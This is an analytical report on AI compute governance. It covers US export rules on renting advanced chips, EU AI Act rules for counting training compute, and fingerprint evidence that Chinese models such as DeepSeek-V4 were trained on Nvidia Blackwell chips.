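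Such a customer would probably lose some performance, because links between distant buildings are much slower than those inside one cluster. Methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, let separate clusters train one model while exchanging updates only occasionally, but this is still harder than training in one place. Separate sites are more convenient for experiments, small models and inference, which don't need all the chips to work together.

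Splitting a rental across sites is also impractical for the largest rentals. Alibaba would need about 250 unlinked sites to use 190,000 H100-equivalents in portions below the limit. The linked-sites provision therefore looks more useful against a large cloud customer than against a company that wants a few thousand chips.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether the rule requires providers to add together the chips rented by separate restricted customers. If ten unconnected Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, the total is 1,000 chips and about 16 million TPP. The operator needs a licence only if it must add their chips together.

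### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content. Much of Meta's capacity goes to recommenders, so the exemption could cover large rentals by Chinese companies in similar businesses.

As written, the exemption requires a system to be designed and used exclusively for recommendations. A&O Shearman notes that the system may not generate text, images, audio, video or software. A company that trained a language model on the same chips at night would lose the exemption. The exporter must also file a report with the bureau.

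However, the exemption depends on the purpose of the computation, which providers cannot easily check. Recommender systems are also trained, so a classifier that recognised AI training from power and network readings might not distinguish them from other kinds of model. To tell them apart, the provider would need either more detailed logs, which require the customer's cooperation, or a reliable way to identify the work from outside.

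### Licences for five countries, and the Emirates

The rule separately requires a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, whatever the chips are for. The US already required such licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The bureau added these five because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high.

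The exemption for American-headquartered recipients and their foreign subsidiaries applies only if the supplier reports to the bureau every month. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports include the product, its TPP, the quantity, the destination, the parties and their ultimate parents. Together with the licence records for other recipients, these reports should give US officials a much better count of chips lawfully arriving in the five countries than Nvidia's revenue table does. The count will still depend on suppliers' declarations and will exclude chips that arrived before November 2026.

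The exemption depends on who receives or uses the chips, so an American server maker could not qualify just by placing the order. Nvidia says that US-based customers placed almost all of its Singapore orders for controlled products in one quarter of 2025. Chips that such customers passed on to a Singaporean data centre would still need a licence.

Summaries of the rule disagree about whether the United Arab Emirates is a sixth new country. The Bureau of Industry and Security names only five in the rule's own summary. Holland & Knight adds the Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities, while A&O Shearman says a licence is needed only where a July 2026 rule would already require one.

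The July rule probably explains the disagreement. It moved the Emirates to a more favourable country group but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips unless they went to approved entities, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*. For the most powerful class of chips, the bureau stated the requirement in the rule's introductory explanation but did not change the regulation itself. Baker McKenzie describes the same division. The November rule therefore seems to have written an existing requirement into the regulation, so listing the Emirates with the five countries where licences are new would be misleading.

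### Objections to the rule

The most serious legal objection is that the bureau may lack the power to regulate rentals. It had earlier advised that computing services fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it this power. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale argues that the bureau's support for the bill suggests it thought it needed new legislation. The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension" of existing ones. Its case is strongest for new shipments, where it is still licensing an export, and weaker where the chips stay in place and only the customer changes.

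The bureau described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that government departments also disagreed about whether to issue it.

Lawyers for the industry also object to the cost and vagueness of the checks. Operators have to track each restricted customer's total TPP across linked sites while customers add and drop chips, and ask about customers they have never dealt with. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" and is unclear about adding customers together, so two careful operators could reach different totals from the same records. These gaps are real, though law firms also have an interest in stressing how hard a rule is to follow, since they sell advice about it. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up capacity to be central to the public comments, which close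 on 19 January 2027.

The rule subjects Asian countries' data-centre industries to licensing decisions made in Washington. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. Singapore refuses to enforce other countries' export controls and Malaysia insists on proof of re-export, and both positions are hard to reconcile with the rule's demands. American partners and allies had protested against the earlier AI Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration dropped it in 2025.

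Another objection is commercial. Jensen Huang has argued, about export controls in general, that the United States would benefit if Nvidia could sell more chips in China. Chinese companies that lose access to rented Nvidia chips may buy more from Huawei. Singh reports that they are gradually doing so, but that many large ones still rely heavily on Nvidia's CUDA software for training. If the rule speeds up this change, some of the computing power now recorded in Southeast Asian rental contracts will move to Huawei chips in China, and estimates of Huawei's chip output for a single year already differ fourfold.

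## The European Union's count of training compute

While American export rules govern chips, the European Union regulates AI models, so it asks developers to count the operations used to train each one.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has extra duties if its general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Developers can't test a model's capabilities before training it, so the Act presumes they are high-impact if training uses more than 10^25 FLOP.

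A developer may contest the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence. The duties apply while the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers the case. The Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold if it finds the model equally capable or influential. Developers have to come forward based on the compute total, and officials can examine the model itself afterwards.

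### Two weeks to notify

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In the notice, the developer gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it arrived at that figure.

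At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, a frontier run on 100,000 H100s passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days and reaches 4.8 × 10^25 after two weeks. Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice when they commit their chips to the run, between a few days and two weeks before it begins.

The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and so stays below the threshold, may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

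The duties also apply only to models that reach the European market. If a company trains a model only for research, or clearly excludes Europe from its distribution, the run may never appear in the Commission's files. A list of notified models would therefore omit some of the world's large training runs, even if every developer obeyed the law.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

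In late August 2026 the Commission sent information requests about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not mean any company has broken the law. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes a Commission official promising "constructive dialogue" with developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October critics were complaining that enforcement was too slow and under-resourced.

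### Thresholds in the United States

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is low by current standards. A quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about 140 times that much computation in ninety days. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a run of that size costs about $7 million. They expected the number of models above the threshold to grow quickly, but their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the ten to twenty most advanced models.

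California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. The California act includes later fine-tuning in the total and counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below both American ones.

President Biden's revoked order on AI, Executive Order 14110, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs, and it required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision, so xAI's original 100,000 in Memphis would have fallen just short. At 8-bit precision, the same chips would have reached about twice the threshold.

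The practical advantage of a cluster threshold is that a building full of chips is easier to find than a training run. But this one was too high to identify everyone who could carry out a reportable run. About 32,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation, and 3,200 can reach the European threshold in the same time.

### One model, three totals

The AI Act's explanatory text says that the training compute total covers activities meant to improve a model before its release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" (synthetic data is material written by another model). This wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. Erben and colleagues propose counting the operations that directly change the final model's parameters, plus those that produce training material specific to that model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles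 for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly all the compute a developer uses to produce the finished system. The Commission's guidelines fall between the two proposals.

Suppose a developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to generate examples for training a smaller one. The developer keeps the examples private and, after several failed attempts, trains the smaller model on them. The table shows what each set of rules would include in the smaller model's total training compute.

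| Activity | FLOP | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 8 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Writing the examples | 3 × 10^24 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Failed runs and discarded branches | 6 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10^25 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Total | | 8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |

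The same model is below the threshold, just above it or nearly five times over, and nobody has lied.

### Synthetic data and failed runs

The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including any samples the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data does not count, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. In the case above, publishing the synthetic examples could therefore bring the total back below the threshold without changing the model.

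Casper and colleagues also exempt free, open resources, but to address this problem they suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance within the previous six months.

Erben and colleagues do not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. The same examples can train many models, auditors would struggle to work out which model wrote them, and a company that bought its data should not get a lower total than one that generated its own. These practical reasons are sensible, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Act's explicit mention of synthetic data generation.

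The dispute over failed runs is about what the total should measure. Erben and colleagues want it to indicate capability, so they would exclude abandoned runs, which leave nothing in the final model's parameters. The Commission likewise excludes work whose only contribution was what people learned from it. Casper and colleagues are more concerned that developers will relabel parts of a project to keep them out of the count.

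I think the narrower count is the better guide to capability, because researchers established how performance relates to compute by studying individual runs. The broader count better reflects the resources behind a model, but it is much harder to calculate. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and one experiment can benefit several later models. Casper and colleagues accept that such cases will remain ambiguous.

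Recomputing intermediate results to save memory causes a similar but smaller problem. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, which raises the total by a third. The Commission leaves these operations out, while Casper and colleagues would include them because the chips performed them. Including them would raise the count for a run from 9 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^25.

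Casper and colleagues would exclude from the count work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting it would give a developer near the threshold a reason to skip it. They would require an auditable justification for each exemption. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because the same techniques often make a model more capable. The Commission excludes tests and evaluations that do not improve the model. This rule is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on the developer's motives.

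### The distillation loophole

The largest item in the table is the compute used to train the teacher model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the teacher's outputs, which can give a small student abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch. If the count leaves out the teacher's training, a developer can do most of the computation there and report only the student's. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole and give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of R1, another model from which it partly learned.

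They found the loophole in the measurement guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, but not in the Commission's draft guidelines, which counted teacher models. The Commission's final version excludes the training of any "parent" model used in distillation, which brings it closer to the industry's view on this point.

The exclusion is defensible. Without it, regulators would need to decide how much of a teacher's training to attribute to each student, and nobody has a reliable way to do this. UltraFeedback, a public dataset used to teach models which answers people prefer, contains outputs from 17 models, many of them from companies that have not disclosed their training compute. A developer that sells the teacher in Europe also has to count the teacher's training anyway.

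The exclusion is more worrying when a company keeps the teacher model to itself. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product. That might cover a private teacher model, but the Commission doesn't give that example. New York's legislature dealt with the problem more directly. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million.

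Casper and colleagues would also make developers itemise their totals, with a calculation and a justification for each activity. Erben and colleagues would let developers group minor activities without detailed tracking, if these made up less than 20% of the total. This would mean less paperwork, but an itemised report would let an official recalculate the total under different rules. In the example above, the official would see the 3 × 10^25 FLOP spent on the teacher even if the law did not count it.

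Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate threshold for cost. A developer can reduce compute by paying people to write training data, or reduce cost by having a model write it, but doing both at once is difficult. Erben and colleagues are less enthusiastic, because the price of computation keeps falling and companies disagree about whether to include salaries and experiments in the cost.

### Ten models combined into one

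Developers can also combine existing models into a new one. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Its training compute could be counted as 10^26 FLOP, the sum of all ten, or as 10^25, the amount used for the largest. Under the second count, the combined model wouldn't exceed the European threshold, because the Act requires *more* than 10^25.

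When a developer combines several models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the training compute of the largest. They argue that combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have, so models whose compute adds up to 10^26 FLOP do not combine into anything like the model that a single run of that size would produce. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if that happens.

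The European Commission, by contrast, counts the compute used to train all the parameters that a developer combines, including existing ones that serve as the starting point for a new model. The total therefore seems to be 10^26, plus the compute for any training after the models are joined.

I think the sum is the safer choice for a regulator. It probably overstates the combined model's abilities, but the developer can contest the presumption with test results. Under the other rule, ten models of 9 × 10^24 each would count as 9 × 10^24 however well they worked together, and the developer would have no reason to disclose how well they did.

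The ten models may also share a base model. Suppose a developer trains one base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, makes ten copies and gives each another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of specialised training. Each copy's total is then 10^25 FLOP, but adding the ten totals would count the base ten times. Counting it once gives 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base once when a developer averages the parameters of several models into one set, so they treat two fairly similar ways of combining models differently.

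The Commission's rules leave a gap when unrelated companies divide the training between them. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25, but neither company would ordinarily have to report it. If the second company were working on behalf of the first, the first would have to count the compute used by both. Casper and colleagues would similarly treat formal partners as a single developer.

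### Low-precision arithmetic

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so switching to 8-bit numbers does not reduce the total. Erben and colleagues agree with this method because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well regardless of the format.

This rule is harder to apply to more extreme designs. BitNet, for example, replaces most multiplications with additions of very short numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the parameter formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model. If the model had the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B, this would reduce the total from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold.

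I don't find this correction convincing. They derive it from energy use, since a multiplication and an addition take 7.66 picojoules in an ordinary model and 0.20 in BitNet, a ratio of about 38. But an addition that uses less energy is still one operation, and their own rule is to count operations equally. A developer could also argue that integer arithmetic does not count at all, because the AI Act refers to floating-point operations. California avoids this argument by counting both integer and floating-point operations.

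In a sparse model, many parameters are zero, and suitable chips can skip multiplying by them. Erben and colleagues count only the operations on the nonzero parameters. Casper and colleagues would also count multiplications by zero whenever the hardware performs them.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both formulas

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to calculate its training compute in two ways. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives

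6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware formula, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports utilisation between 38% and 43%, with 41% for the main configuration of 16,384 chips. At that rate, the formula gives

30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware result is 18% higher. At 38% utilisation it would be 4.2 × 10^25, and at 43% it would be 4.7 × 10^25.

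Attention accounts for about a third of the gap. The hardware result is only 11% higher than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, which includes attention.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from applying a utilisation figure for normal running to every hour on the model card. Chips also spend time starting up, saving progress and recovering from faults, when they do little or no useful work. The hardware result would equal 4.06 × 10^25 if utilisation averaged 37% over all the hours. Faults alone are unlikely to explain the lower average. They interrupted the Llama 3 run about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these interruptions reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

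Later training stages may also contribute to the gap between the two estimates, since chips often run less efficiently in them. Erben and colleagues put one such stage, supervised fine-tuning, at roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the main run. If the model card's hours cover these stages, the hardware formula includes compute that the 15.6 trillion token figure leaves out.

The gap makes no legal difference for Llama, which is at about four times the European threshold by either method, but it could matter for a smaller model. With the same gap, a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the parameter formula would come to about 1.06 × 10^25 by the hardware formula. The Commission lets developers use either method, so a developer near the threshold could choose the lower result and remain within the 30% margin.

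Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product), which here is 9.8 × 10^24, still just below the threshold. They found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 pairs of estimates, so Llama's figures agree unusually well.

### Checking a declared run

Comparing the results of the two formulas can show whether a declaration is consistent. If Meta had wanted to report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama, understating the number of tokens would not have been enough, because the reported chip-hours would still have implied a run about five times as large. Meta would also have had to cut the reported chip-hours from 30.8 million to about 7.3 million, which would mean 16,384 chips had finished in 19 days instead of 78.

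A dishonest developer could make both changes. The parameters, tokens, hours and utilisation all come from the company's own records, so two matching totals do not prove that any of the inputs are true. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest a third estimate based on the energy consumption that developers must document under the Act, but the developer supplies that number too.

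Small discrepancies are also poor evidence of fraud, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues consider a difference of more than tenfold implausible enough to suggest non-compliance. For smaller differences, the Commission can use its new powers to demand the inputs and an explanation.

A cloud provider's records are better evidence because they come from a different company. They would be less useful for a developer that trains on its own chips, as Meta did, or rents from a closely connected firm. The Commission would also struggle to obtain many of these records, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues propose a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud providers to confirm the declared totals. Honest companies might well agree, but a refusal would prove little, since cloud contracts often protect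 customers' confidentiality.

Regulators could also investigate models that perform much better than their declared compute suggests, since researchers can estimate how much compute a model of a given ability normally needs. Regulators would not need the developer's records, and they could apply the same test to undeclared models. But training methods keep improving, and a model may do unexpectedly well because of better data or because it was trained on a strong model's outputs. I would use this test to decide which developers to question, not to calculate a fine.

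### Finding an undeclared run

If a developer reports nothing, officials don't have two totals to compare and must first discover that a run might have taken place. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for companies with enough computing power and then asking what they did with it. Customer checks by cloud providers could identify companies that rent large amounts of computing power, and a register of large clusters could identify those that own it.

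Officials could build much of this register from public information. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. A reporting duty like the one in Order 14110 would add clusters that companies do not advertise, and chip sellers could report large orders. Erben and colleagues would reserve satellite images and other intelligence methods mainly for companies that officials suspect of persistent false reporting.

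The minimum size of cluster to include on the register is hard to choose. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could form at most 200 clusters of 100,000, few enough to watch. But 3,200 H100s can pass the European threshold in ninety days, and the world's supply could form more than 6,000 clusters of that size. The real number is certainly lower, because many chips are in much larger clusters and others are scattered. Even so, a register of every cluster capable of a reportable run would list many data centres that had never trained a large model.

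Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would make this easier. The smallest cluster that could finish a reportable run in ninety days would have about 32,000 H100s, and at most about 620 such clusters could exist. A developer could still use a smaller cluster for longer, and officials would still have to establish what the chips were used for.

An AI company's engineers can see which training runs it started, how long they lasted and whether the reported total left something out, so a whistleblower could reveal that the company made a false declaration or failed to make one. The AI Act already applies the EU's 2019 directive protecting people who report breaches of European law. Erben and colleagues leave open whether this is enough, and also suggest secure channels for anonymous reports. The protection is probably weakest for the engineers best placed to report,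 because most frontier developers employ their engineers mainly in the United States or China.

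## DeepSeek: judging a training run by the chips a company is said to have

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to calculate the training compute with both formulas. It said less about the hardware it used for the next generation, V4, so US officials, journalists and an independent researcher have tried to work out which chips it used and how many.

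### DeepSeek-V3 by both formulas

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives

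6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a third of the European threshold.

DeepSeek also declared 2.788 million chip-hours, which is 57 days on 2,048 chips. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, took 2.664 million of those hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, which the H800 shares, the chips could have performed at most

2.788 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

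The parameter formula gives 33% of this, which is a believable utilisation for a large run, so the declared hours and tokens are consistent with each other.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' peak speed and halves the utilisation to about 17%. An analyst who knew the chip-hours and the number format but assumed the usual 40% utilisation would still have estimated 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.4 times the real total.

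All these figures come from DeepSeek, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt them. The figures are consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong.

### What the $5.6 million left out

V3 became famous for its low training cost. DeepSeek estimated this at $5.576 million by multiplying the chip-hours used by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this figure left out its earlier research and its experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training R1, the model whose outputs were used to help train V3.

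Renting a cluster for two months is also much cheaper than buying one. An H100 with its share of a server costs an estimated $35,000 or so, which means 2,048 of them would cost about $72 million. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the bans on chip shipments and never money.

### One cluster and a company's whole stock

A company that reports a training run on 2,048 chips may own many more, because it also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. Final training runs probably used less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025. If the 2,048 chips used for V3 were a quarter of DeepSeek's capacity, the company had about 8,000 chips. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek's business is different from OpenAI's, but it shows how a technical report and a much larger outside estimate of the company's chips could both be right.

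Reports about V4 can cause the same confusion. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company had several thousand Blackwells for developing the model. If it had 5,000, they could perform 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. By the parameter formula, training the larger V4 model took about a quarter of that. The report could still be right about the chips, because developing a model includes the experiments and failed attempts before the final run.

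### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives their parameter counts and number of training tokens but, unlike the introduction to the V3 report, doesn't give the chip type or chip-hours. Readers can therefore estimate the training compute only with the formula based on parameters and tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of European threshold |
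|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

V4-Pro's training compute is so close to 10^25 FLOP that whether it exceeds that threshold depends on the details of the count. If attention added 6%, as it did for Llama, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25. It may have added less, because V4 uses a compressed form of attention. Post-training also counts, and 3 × 10^23 FLOP of it would be enough to reach the threshold. Since the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, DeepSeek could honestly report a figure above or below 10^25.

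PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly denied Nvidia and AMD early access* cites Reuters' sources, who say that DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4 but withheld it from Nvidia and AMD. Early access would help Huawei prepare its chips to run the finished model, but it is not evidence of which chips trained it. Singh reports that DeepSeek intends to train V5, planned for 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. If it does, analysts will learn almost nothing about that run from Nvidia's sales or US export licences.

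### What US officials have claimed

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, and predicted that the company would remove technical signs of American hardware before releasing the model.

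The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. The claim is specific, and the official may have had access to good intelligence, but outsiders have very little basis for judging it because the official is unnamed and the evidence is unpublished. The chips' location matters most legally, because the United States has not allowed Blackwells into China, whereas Chinese companies could generally rent them abroad at the time.

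DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. China's embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls", and a foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, made a similar claim about another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Citing US intelligence, he said the company had used banned Nvidia chips, Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. Kratsios put his name to the claim, which gives it somewhat more weight, but outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind it.

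### Chip traces in the published parameters

The first technical evidence came on 12 November 2026 from Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher whose claims about Chinese models and Blackwells appeared earlier. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, he examined models whose parameters anyone can download and found traces of Blackwell hardware in six of them, from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper, the previous generation of Nvidia chips.

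The method depends on how the software sets a model's parameters just before training. It takes each parameter's starting value from a generator of seemingly random numbers, which always produces the same numbers from the same initial setting, called the seed. A chip divides the job of filling in billions of parameters among many threads that run in parallel, and the number of threads determines where each number goes. For example, the first of three threads fills positions 1, 4 and 7, while the first of four fills positions 1, 5 and 9.

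Chips with more processing units use more threads. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) lists 270,336 threads for an H100, H200 or H800, 303,104 for a B200 or B300, and 311,296 for the GB200 and GB300 chips in Nvidia's large racks.

Training then changes most of the parameters. But a few, such as those for tokens that never occur in the training data, barely change, and many others keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for those that best reproduced these traces of the starting values, then tested the best matches on parameters he had left out of the search.

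With so many attempts, some combination will match by luck. He calculated that the best lucky match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also identified the right hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

DePue checked the V4-Flash result on real chips. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that a B300 running ordinary software exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of parameters. An H100 reproduced the preserved rows of V3 but none of V4-Flash's. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows DePue tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

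An AMD chip, the MI300X, can produce the same layouts if its owner switches on only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash by checking 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips calculate slightly differently. The published parameters matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. He could not rule out the MI300X for the other five models, but a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in this unusual way. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so companies that trained on it would still have used restricted hardware.

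The evidence that a Blackwell created V4-Flash's starting values is therefore strong. It is slightly weaker for Kimi K3, where the AMD explanation has not been ruled out. It is weaker still for V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Ant's Ling-3.1-flash and Kimi K3.1-Pro, which DePue did not test on a physical Blackwell. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he does not name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November.

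### From starting values to a training run

Creating the starting values is a tiny part of the work, and a developer could do it on one machine and train on another. DePue infers that training probably took place on Blackwells, which is reasonable because engineers would normally start a model on the cluster where they meant to train it. One exception is Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which has mostly Hopper-era parameters and a small part that matches a B200 or B300.

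The traces also can't distinguish chips with the same number of threads. They support DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on Hopper chips, but they would look the same if it had used banned H100s.

They also do not show where the chips were, and DePue says his findings do not establish a breach of export controls. The four companies had not commented in the sources The Vanguard reviewed for *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

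DePue also estimates how many chips each run needed. For V4-Pro, his best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, within a range of 750 to 6,000. He divided the training compute from the parameter formula by the speed of the chips, assuming 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months, so the chip estimate can't be used as an independent check on that compute. The Vanguard reports that he isn't confident in the chip numbers. The published cost of the largest clusters has also varied. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* gives $200 million to $300 million, while DePue's report now gives $150 million to $200 million.

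If the estimate is roughly right, V4-Pro needed surprisingly little hardware. 2,500 Blackwells would fill about 35 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary recorded orders for up to 1,055 such racks from Megaspeed, about thirty times as many. A run of V4-Pro's size would be too small to notice in any national total of smuggled or rented chips.

The newest Alibaba models that DePue could examine still carry traces of Hopper chips, despite those orders for Blackwell racks. An analyst who saw only the orders could easily have made the opposite mistake and expected a model trained on Blackwell chips. The racks may never have arrived, or Alibaba may have used them to serve customers or to train models whose parameters it has not published.

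### Fewer operations for a similar model

Chip counts can also mislead when they include every chip, because a developer may need fewer operations than expected. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that V3 performed at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B. Yet Meta declared 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama, eleven times as many as DeepSeek declared for V3.

V3 took fewer chip-hours than Llama because it required less arithmetic. It was trained on nearly as many tokens but had only an eleventh of the active parameters, because its mixture-of-experts design uses just 5.5% of the model for each token. In V4-Pro, that share is down to about 3%. Both companies got about the same amount of arithmetic from each chip-hour, roughly 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the parameter formula.

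DeepSeek's engineers also worked around the H800's slow links, which would normally leave chips waiting for data from one another. They removed much of this disadvantage by arranging the work so that nearly all communication between chips took place while the chips were calculating.

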